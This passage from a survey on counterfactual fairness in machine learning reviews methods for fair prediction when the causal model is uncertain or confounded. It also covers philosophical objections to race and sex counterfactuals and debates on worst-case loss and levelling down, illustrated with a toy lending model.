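Russell and colleagues object to giving each causal model a probability and averaging the classifiers that are fair under each, because the average may be unfair under every model. This happens in the toy world, where the score $x_1 + 2x_2$ is fair if the first expert is right and $x_2$ is fair if the second is. Their average, $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, gives twins scores half a point apart whichever expert is right. Russell and colleagues add that a regulator may want a bound on the worst violation across all viable models.

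That second reason points towards a maximum, which fits worst-twin training naturally:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{j}\, \max_{a}\; \ell\big(v_i^{(a,j)}, y_i, \theta\big).$$

The uncertainty set is now the union of a person's twin sets under all the models. With the first two experts, this objective penalises $x_1 + 2x_2$, which looks fair to the first expert, and prefers $-a + x_1 + x_2$. However, the maximum does not depend on how plausible each model is, so one expert with an implausible model can push the classifier a long way towards a constant.

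Russell and colleagues tested their penalty on two datasets, with race as the attribute and two causal models for each dataset. The first covers more than 20,000 American law students, and the classifier predicts their first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. One model treats the noise in each score as separate, while the other assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects all the scores. The second dataset is COMPAS, for which the models differ in whether a defendant's record and current charge affect the official risk score.

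The fairness condition had to hold for 95% of people under both models. On the law data, the error rose steadily from that of an unconstrained model towards that of a constant predictor as $\varepsilon$ shrank. On COMPAS, both a linear classifier and a three-layer network clearly beat a constant predictor even at strict settings. The experiments show that a compromise between two models is feasible, but not how well the method works with ten models, or with two that are both wrong.

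In *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) merge the experts' models instead. The experts vote on each possible arrow. The procedure then removes the sensitive attribute and everything downstream of it, and pools the experts' predictions from the remaining variables. By an earlier impossibility theorem, no voting rule for arrows can meet four reasonable conditions together, so Zennaro and Ivanovska give one up and let the order in which the experts consider the arrows affect the result. The prediction is fair in the merged graph, but if the vote misses a real arrow from the attribute to a feature, the predictor can still use that feature.

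### Hidden common causes

A causal model normally assumes that its noise terms are independent. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, study what happens when they are not, for instance because family background raises both a student's grades and test scores. They build a predictor from the noise terms of a Model A, which assumes independence. They then fit a Model B in which noise terms may be correlated, use it to generate the "true" twins, and measure

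$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(\hat{u}_i) - h(\hat{u}_i')\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat{u}_i$ are the noise terms that Model A assigns to a person, and $\hat{u}_i'$ are those it assigns to the person's twin under Model B. The analyst sets a limit on the correlations and looks for the largest CFU within that limit. An expert can then judge whether a correlation big enough to do serious harm is believable.

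With two features, the worst case lies at the limit, but with more it may not, because some sets of correlations are impossible. For example, if one variable has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated. The general method therefore uses gradient ascent to search over whole correlation matrices.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this to the law school data and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. Race was the sensitive attribute in both. Unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9 on the law data, and rose again near 1. It was always lower than for two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without.

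That comparison uses two different measures. For the ordinary predictors, "unfairness" is the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's, not a gap between twins.

In the toy model, suppose $U_1$ and $U_2$ have a correlation of 0.5. A regression of $X_2$ on $A$ and $X_1$ then estimates the direct effect of $A$ as 0 instead of 1, and the slope on income as −0.5 instead of −1. These errors cancel in the total effect, so changing $A$ still raises $X_1$ by 2 and lowers $X_2$ by 1, and the full twins are correct. Only path-specific twins are wrong, because they rely on the estimate of the direct effect.

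The same cancellation happens in the polynomial models that Kilbertus and colleagues use, as long as the hidden cause is unrelated to $A$ and the fitting doesn't penalise large weights. Their fitting does penalise large weights, so that penalty or numerical trouble probably caused much of the unfairness they measured. They suspect that a slight misspecification caused the early jump and that instability caused the late one.

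A hidden cause is dangerous when it is related to the attribute, as the rich region in the table is. It then changes the estimated effect of $A$, and this can't be detected from the data because the fitted noise terms still look independent of $A$.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, compute an interval for the auditor's chosen counterfactual measure, because the data may not determine a single value. They use an algorithm to list the causal graphs compatible with the data, discard those that contradict what is known about the subject, and sample many complete models for each remaining graph. The method works for any categorical data and needs no assumption of linearity.

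On COMPAS, they find that being older directly lowers the official score, and that the score is higher for African-American defendants through a spurious path, meaning factors associated with race but not caused by it. A twin that keeps those factors fixed would not show the racial gap.

### Uncertainty about the graph

Ten variables allow about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ causal graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to propose candidates. They resample the training data, usually 100 times, run the algorithm on each sample within limits set by the analyst, and collect every graph that fits. Each graph gives its own twins and so its own flip rate. They turn the spread of these rates into a confidence interval for the audit.

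They first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with an attribute $A$ and two features. The table gives results for a logistic regression that does not use $A$ as an input. The rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if $A$ changed from 0 to 1.

| What the analyst tells the algorithm | Average flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0–60.0% |
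| $A$ comes before both features | 57.9% | 50.0–66.7% |
| $A$ does not affect $X_1$ | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| $A$ does not affect $X_2$ | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Without any guidance the audit is useless, because the data alone are often not enough to determine whether $A$ causes $X_1$ or the reverse. Assuming that $A$ comes first, which is hard to dispute for an attribute like sex at birth, is enough to show that over half of these decisions would flip. But an analyst who forbids the arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ gets a near-perfect result with a narrow interval. The interval measures only how much the result varies across the graphs the analyst allows, so it can be narrow even when the analyst has excluded the right graph.

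On COMPAS, the researchers allowed race, age and sex to affect the other features but not the reverse, and the algorithm still produced 352 graphs. Of the white defendants whom a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5% (interval 24.5–29.1%) would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American. The figure for a random forest was 42.2%. Neither classifier used race as an input. On Adult, the audit found no clear discrimination until the researchers restricted the causal directions in a similar way. It then found unfairness towards women with high confidence.

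These intervals are surprisingly narrow, and for one COMPAS classifier both ends are 28.8%. They don't account for nonlinear relationships, because all the fitted equations are linear, or for hidden variables, which the method assumes don't exist.

### A minimax method without structural equations

Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, try to avoid the causal model. They train three networks: an encoder that turns the non-sensitive features into a summary $Z$, and two predictors, one using $Z$ alone and the other using $Z$ and the sensitive attribute. They train the encoder so that the first predictor is accurate and the second has no advantage over it. They argue that if adding the attribute to $Z$ doesn't improve prediction, $Z$ must be free of the attribute's influence.

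The toy model shows why this doesn't follow. The chance of repaying depends only on $X_1 + X_2$, so an encoder that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ gives the best possible accuracy from those features, and the rival predicts no better when it is also given $A$. This encoder fully satisfies the objective, but its output is the original unfair score, with twins a full point apart and a twin flip rate of 34.1%. The method instead requires the outcome to be independent of the attribute among people with the same $Z$, which is close to calibration.

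On the law school data, the method had an average error of 0.900, compared with 0.870 for a linear regression on all the features. Linear predictors built on two causal graphs had errors of 0.906 and 0.914, and a version of Russell and colleagues' approach had 0.917. On COMPAS, that version reached a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than guessing, as did a logistic regression built on one of the two graphs. The three-network method reached 66.8%. Requiring fairness under both graphs seems to have made the predictor as inaccurate as the one built on the stricter graph alone, although Duong and colleagues' version of the approach may differ from the original.

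Their fairness results are harder to interpret because none of their measures compares twins. On COMPAS they use the Theil index, a measure of inequality from economics, which they compute from the difference between each person's prediction and outcome, without using race or sex. On the law data they use a distance between distributions of predictions. Their method scores 0.009 on it, and gradient boosting with every feature, including race and sex, scores 0.010.

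Duong and colleagues understandably chose these substitutes because earlier studies generated test twins from a causal model, and nobody can verify such twins.

### Checks that do not reuse the training twins

When the same causal model generates the twins for training and testing, a low flip rate shows only that training worked. The bank with the wrong income coefficient would measure its flexible classifier as perfectly fair. Grari and colleagues' simulation of an insurer shows how much such a measurement can understate the gap on true twins.

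Simulation is the most direct independent check. For their law school experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on the real records and used it to produce artificial students and their twins. They used these twins only to score the methods under test. This tests a method fairly, but a bank still can't tell whether its own equations are right.

Real data can reveal some errors. If nothing else is associated with the attribute, the generated twins of people with $A = 0$ should be distributed like real people with $A = 1$. The bank with the wrong coefficient would fail this test, because its generated twins would have an average income of 1, while the real group's average is 2. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model is correct, because a model with the reversed income equation also passes, and so does one whose estimated effect is distorted by a hidden cause.

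Randomised experiments can supply real counterfactuals in a few settings, such as when researchers send out résumés with randomly assigned names. For images, people can inspect the edited twins.

Group statistics need no twins, but faults in the data can make them unreliable. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 standard fairness datasets in *The Fragility of Fairness* for three faults: labels that stand in for the real outcome, missing parts of the population, and other policies of the same institution that affect the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates. Every dataset had at least one fault, and 61% had all three. Realistic levels of these faults could make many fairness measures almost uninformative. Demographic parity was the least affected, and measures based on how often positive predictions are correct were the most affected.

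Approval rates can at least set limits on the twin flip rate. Fawkes and colleagues show how to compute such limits under stated assumptions about the data. The simplest assumption is that nothing causes the attribute or is otherwise associated with it. The toy bank that approves everyone with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ accepts 50.0% of people with $A = 0$ and 84.1% of people with $A = 1$. Under that assumption, between 34.1% and 65.9% of applicants must have a twin who gets a different decision, whatever the structural equations are. For the rule $U_2 > -0.5$, which accepts 69.1% of each group, the limits are 0% and 61.8%. An auditor with no causal model beyond that assumption can therefore prove that the first rule is unfair. The second rule is fair, but the auditor can't prove it from the approval rates.

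## Whether a person's twin of another race or sex makes sense, and why the worst case should count

Checking whether a generated twin is accurate assumes there is a right answer to what a woman would have been like as a man. Several philosophers and legal scholars doubt this, arguing that race and sex shape so much of a person's life that someone of a different race or sex would not be the same person.

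### Why race may not be something one can switch

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, takes her title from a 1984 television sketch. The comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and walks around New York, where a shop gives him a free newspaper and a bank lends him \$50,000 without collateral or identification. This looks like an ideal experiment, with one man and two races. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no experiment can isolate race in this way:

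1. In the usual statistical sense, race causes a decision if the same person, differing only in race, would have received a different one.
2. This makes sense only if race can change while everything else about the person stays the same.
3. Race in America is a position in a system of social relations that grew out of slavery, colonisation and segregation. It shapes people's schooling, neighbourhoods and work, and also how others interpret these things.
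4. A change of race would therefore change much of the rest of the person. All an experimenter can change separately is an outward sign, such as skin colour, and that sign is not race.

She compares the attempt to isolate race with asking what Germanness does to a country after removing its history, institutions, culture and language.

The requirement that everything else stay the same appears in Judea Pearl's account of employment discrimination, which is quoted in *Beneath Every Application of Causal Inference to ML Lies a Ridiculously Hard Social Science Problem* (2023). Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, holds that a discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have treated the employee the same way if only the employee's race had been different.

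But this describes the auditor who edits one column, whereas a counterfactual twin's income and debts change too. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, overlook this difference when they say that counterfactual fairness assumes a person's other features remain the same. Later they ask how anyone knows what does not depend on the attribute, and that question does apply to twins.

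A full twin counts as "the same person" mainly because it keeps the original person's noise terms. The toy applicant earns 1.2 more than the average woman, so her twin earns 1.2 more than the average man. This rule is clear, but it may predict her life as a man poorly. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) points out that a job candidate who had lived her whole life as a person of another race would probably never have applied for the same job. It seems better to treat the full twin as a standard of comparison, someone who did equally well relative to their circumstances.

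### Effects of sex, or parts of it

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises an objection that applies more directly to causal models. These models assume modularity, which means that one can change one equation without changing the others. In the toy model, an analyst could represent equal pay by replacing $X_1 = 2A + U_1$ with $X_1 = 1 + U_1$, while assuming that sex still had the same direct effect on savings and debts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption is mistaken, because many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

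Their analogy is Catholicism. Suppose a diagram has one arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and another to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity would then allow all Catholics to go to synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. But Mass and the papacy are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not effects of it, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

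They apply this to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl counts only the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination, and separates it from the effect through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, and part of why discrimination by sex matters. Without such social patterns, they argue, rejecting women would be like rejecting people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. It would be irrational and perhaps mean, but would lack the distinctive wrong of discrimination.

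This objection is stronger against path-specific twins than against full ones. A path-specific twin might keep a woman's choice of department while changing her sex, which assumes that the two can be separated, whereas a full twin changes both. The toy applicant's twin has an income of 3.2 whether income is an effect of sex or a part of it. The objection is therefore a reason to let more features change, but not necessarily a reason to stop computing twins.

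Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that designers must choose between three accounts of race. On the first, race does not exist, so there is nothing to change. On the second, race is a social category that matters mainly for fighting injustice, and it may make no sense to vary it apart from that purpose. On the third, race is a biological trait, which is easy to switch in a model, but this account is scientifically outdated. They also argue that a counterfactual has no definite truth value until someone decides which imagined worlds are most similar to ours, and that people with different backgrounds will decide differently. They do not reject all use of counterfactuals, but give designers ten sets of questions to answer, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted and what they lose by turning race into a random variable.

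The three-way choice is too restrictive, because a category can depend on social practice and still affect what happens to people, as money does. Several replies use this point to defend different kinds of twin.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

The statisticians Greiner and Rubin, whose proposal Kohler-Hausmann discusses, suggest studying the effect of perceived race. The experiment then acts on the employer instead of the applicant. It changes only the race the employer perceives, and everything that happened before the employer learned the applicant's race stays fixed. Résumé tests that swap names rely on this reasoning.

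Kohler-Hausmann objects that identical qualifications can mean different things to an employer. Schools in Black and white neighbourhoods differ in average quality because of segregation and neglect, so an employer may value the same high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) add that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with the legal category of "disparate treatment", so their studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

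For a classifier, however, the intervention is clear, because an engineer can change one name in a file and leave every other character the same. If the classifier then gives less weight to the diploma, the change in its score includes that effect. The reply therefore justifies using swapped names, swapped identity terms and edited faces to test how a system responds to its input, but it doesn't justify using a twin with a different income, because that income comes from an imagined life and not from anyone's perception.

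Weinberger thinks that perception alone leaves out what makes these tests informative. A name matters in a résumé test because it reliably signals race, and experimenters choose names for that reason. He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity depends on social convention, yet authenticity is more than the label. Similarly, race can be a social category without being identical to the signs people recognise it by.

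His account also covers tests in which nobody's apparent race changes. Grogger and Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day with stops at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race. All these tests measure the direct effect of race on a decision, not its effect through qualifications. This supports using twins that differ only in the signals of the attribute, including some path-specific twins, but does not justify using full twins.

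### Changing circumstances instead of race

In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) study regressions that predict an outcome such as health from race and socioeconomic status. They interpret the coefficient for race as the part of the gap between racial groups that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status. This interpretation does not require imagining a change in anyone's race. Their *Rejoinder* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) adds that the coefficient's meaning depends on whether the regression uses socioeconomic status from early or later in life.

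In the toy lending model, 50% of people with $A = 0$ would repay, compared with 70% of people with $A = 1$. Suppose a policy gave people with $A = 0$ incomes drawn at random from those of the other group. Their borrowing would rise with their incomes, so $X_1 + X_2$ would still equal $U_2$ and the 20-point gap in repayment would remain. A government could use this result without asking what any woman would have been like as a man. But the calculation compares groups and draws incomes at random, so it gives no individual a twin. It can therefore be used to defend causal claims about inequality, but not the worst-twin loss.

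Kohler-Hausmann doubts even this reading, because a society with equal incomes might treat race differently, which could change the remaining gap. VanderWeele and Robinson also offer a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This is closer to a full twin, but it requires that one could in principle change all of these and adequately control for confounding.

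### Describing race at two levels

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give the most general reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that race may consist partly of traits such as names, education and work history. They put race in one causal model and its components in another, with a rule that links the two. Their illustration is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In one model the bird pecks because an object is crimson, and in a simpler one it pecks because the object is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but both models are correct, and neither contains both variables. Similarly, changing a person's race means changing enough of its components that the person would count as belonging to another race.

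A person's twin of another race or sex makes sense only if different ways of making the change have roughly the same effect. To change the race a résumé suggests, one could replace "Greg" with "Jamal", or Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If employers respond differently to the two edits, "the effect of race" has no single value. Mossé and colleagues think that whether race is consistent enough to serve as a cause is largely an empirical question.

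Under their reply, full twins still make sense in principle, but only if we say exactly which features make up the attribute. If several sets of changes seem reasonable, a person has several possible twins of the same race, and worst-twin training could include them all. This would protect against the least favourable interpretation of race, but would probably make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

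Even then, a twin can be used to answer only the first of two questions that Mossé and colleagues distinguish: whether a person would have fared better with a different race in society as it is, and whether she would have fared better if race itself had meant something different.

### Which effects count as unfair

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can reach a high shelf. A woman who is 160 cm tall cannot reach it, but her full twin, a man of 173 cm, can. A male twin of her height would also be refused. If a cheap step stool would let her do the work, the rule excludes many women for little reason, and the full twin seems the right comparison. If short people cannot do the job safely, many would accept the rule. People who disagree about the rule can still agree that sex affects height and height affects reach.

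A gap in employment is a harder case. Suppose a woman took three years off to raise children, her male twin would have taken none, and a hiring classifier deducts 0.2 points for each year away. Her full twin scores 0.6 points higher. An employer may say that the gap signals outdated skills, while a critic may answer that the classifier penalises her for an unequal division of childcare. The causal model gives the 0.6-point difference but doesn't show who is right. Testing her skills directly might remove the need to consider the gap, but if she lost skills during those years, the same question would arise.

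Path-specific methods do not avoid the question. They keep only the effects on paths "deemed 'fair'", in the words of an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), so someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which Mossé and colleagues discuss, the American Supreme Court had to choose what to hold fixed when comparing a man with his female twin. An employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority held his attraction to men fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, so they found sex discrimination. The dissenters held his attraction to his own sex fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The two sides agreed about how the employer behaved, but the decision flips only with the majority's twin.

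The same problem arises when researchers send actors to job interviews. If a man and a woman both wear skirts, their clothes are identical, but only the man is breaking a convention. Mossé and colleagues argue that this comparison can be sensible for detecting unfair treatment of men who do not conform. It would be a poor test of how an employer treats typical men and women.

Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an action, as "chivalry" and "piety" do. In her example, an employer says he dismissed a woman because she needed physical accommodations, not because she was pregnant. To call this pregnancy discrimination, one has to know what pregnancy involves and have a view of what is fair given those facts.

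She concludes that counterfactuals cannot define discrimination, but she accepts résumé tests as evidence of it because they reflect the widely held view that people with the same credentials should get the same response. So in practice her position is compatible with using twins once someone has defended the comparison on moral grounds. Anyone who trains a classifier on the worst loss over twins makes the same kind of judgement when choosing which twins to include.

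### Why take the largest loss?

Even if everyone agreed on the twins, a bank could minimise the average loss over a person and their twins instead of the largest. Suppose a woman has a loss of 1.5 and her male twin a loss of 0.1. The average is 0.8, the same as if both had a loss of 0.8. But the man is imaginary, so his low loss does not make up for hers. The largest loss does differ between the two cases, at 1.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

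The argument is weaker when the figures are reversed and the real woman has a loss of 0.1 and her imaginary twin 1.5, because nobody has yet suffered the larger loss. But in the toy model, twins of women have the same distribution as real men, so a mistake about her twin is likely to affect some real applicant. Where the twins resemble nobody, the only argument left for using the maximum is that a decision should not depend on sex, even when this favours the person concerned.

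Using the maximum also resembles John Rawls's argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it, and thought they would protect the worst position. Someone who did not know their own sex might want a bank to protect their worst-treated twin for the same reason. But the economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the average, arguing that a person equally likely to be anyone should maximise their expected welfare. The choice between maximum and average depends partly on how cautious one thinks such a person should be.

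Rawls, however, is concerned with the worst-off people, whereas the worst-twin loss takes the maximum across versions of one person and then averages across people. Suppose classifier P gives Ann and her twin a loss of 0.9 each, and Ben and his twin 0.1 each. Classifier Q gives Ann and her twin 0.6 each, and Ben and his twin 0.5 each. Ann is worse off than Ben under both classifiers, but she does better under Q than under P. Worst-twin training still selects P, because its average loss is 0.50 and Q's is 0.55. The method protects Ann from being treated worse because of her sex, but she can still be treated badly whatever her sex.

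Loss also measures how wrong a prediction is, so the twin with the largest loss is not necessarily the one treated worst. If the applicant repaid, that twin has the lowest score and the most reason to complain, but if the applicant defaulted, it is the twin most likely to get the loan. For applicants who defaulted, training on the maximum loss therefore protects the lender from the score that is too high by the most. A method that always protected the worst-treated twin would try to raise the lowest score whatever the label, and with nothing to balance it, would approve everyone.

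### Equality by making some people worse off

A bank can equalise decisions between twins by refusing the twin it used to approve. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods produce equality by making every group worse off, or by lowering the better-performing groups to the level of the worst. They find that researchers usually do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify this.

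The toy bank has several ways to treat twins alike:

| Approve an applicant if | Approved, $A = 0$ | Approved, $A = 1$ | Error rate | Worst-twin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ | 50.0% | 84.1% | 29.5% | 50.7% |
| $U_2 > 0$ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| $U_2 > -0.5$ | 69.1% | 69.1% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| $U_2 > -1$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Switching from the original rule to $U_2 > 0$ is levelling down, because nobody gains a loan and about a third of the people with $A = 1$ lose one. The worst-twin error still falls from 50.7% to 33.9%.

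Raising the smaller of two twins' losses to match the larger leaves the worst-twin loss unchanged, whereas a penalty on the gap between twins would reward it. The worst-twin loss therefore has some resistance to levelling down losses, but it can still reward refusing loans to both twins. If an applicant defaulted and their twins used to get different decisions, refusing both corrects the bank's mistake about the approved twin. The objective improves because the bank predicts better, even though no applicant is better off.

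One reply is that equal treatment matters even when nobody gains from it. If the bank refuses a woman a loan because of her sex, she can object to the reason for the decision, and that objection no longer applies if the bank holds men to the same standard. This reply is persuasive if the standard is defensible, but much less so if the bank could have met her objection by lending to her. Another reply is that losing a loan is not always a harm, since a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never borrowed.

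Levelling down is also avoidable here. The rule $U_2 > -1$ approves everyone the original rule approved, plus another third of the people with $A = 0$, and has a slightly lower error rate than $U_2 > 0$. A bank that wanted to rule out levelling down could require that neither group's approval rate fall, then minimise the worst-twin loss among the remaining rules. It would have more defaults than under $U_2 > 0$ because it would be lending to more people.

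When the number of places is fixed, treating twins alike redistributes places, since every place that one person loses goes to somebody else. If the toy bank could make only as many loans as before, the best rule that treats twins alike would approve 67.1% of each group. The approval rate would rise by 17 percentage points for people with $A = 0$ and fall by 17 points for people with $A = 1$.

Mittelstadt and co-authors propose that researchers examine the harms a system causes and aim for substantive opportunities instead of equality for its own sake. For worst-twin training, this would mean reporting who gains and who loses under the new classifier, alongside its twin flip rate. It could also mean changing the loss so that refusing someone who would have repaid carries a larger penalty than approving someone who would have defaulted. In the toy model, a larger penalty for wrongful refusals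 lowers the cutoff on $U_2$, so more people in both groups get loans.
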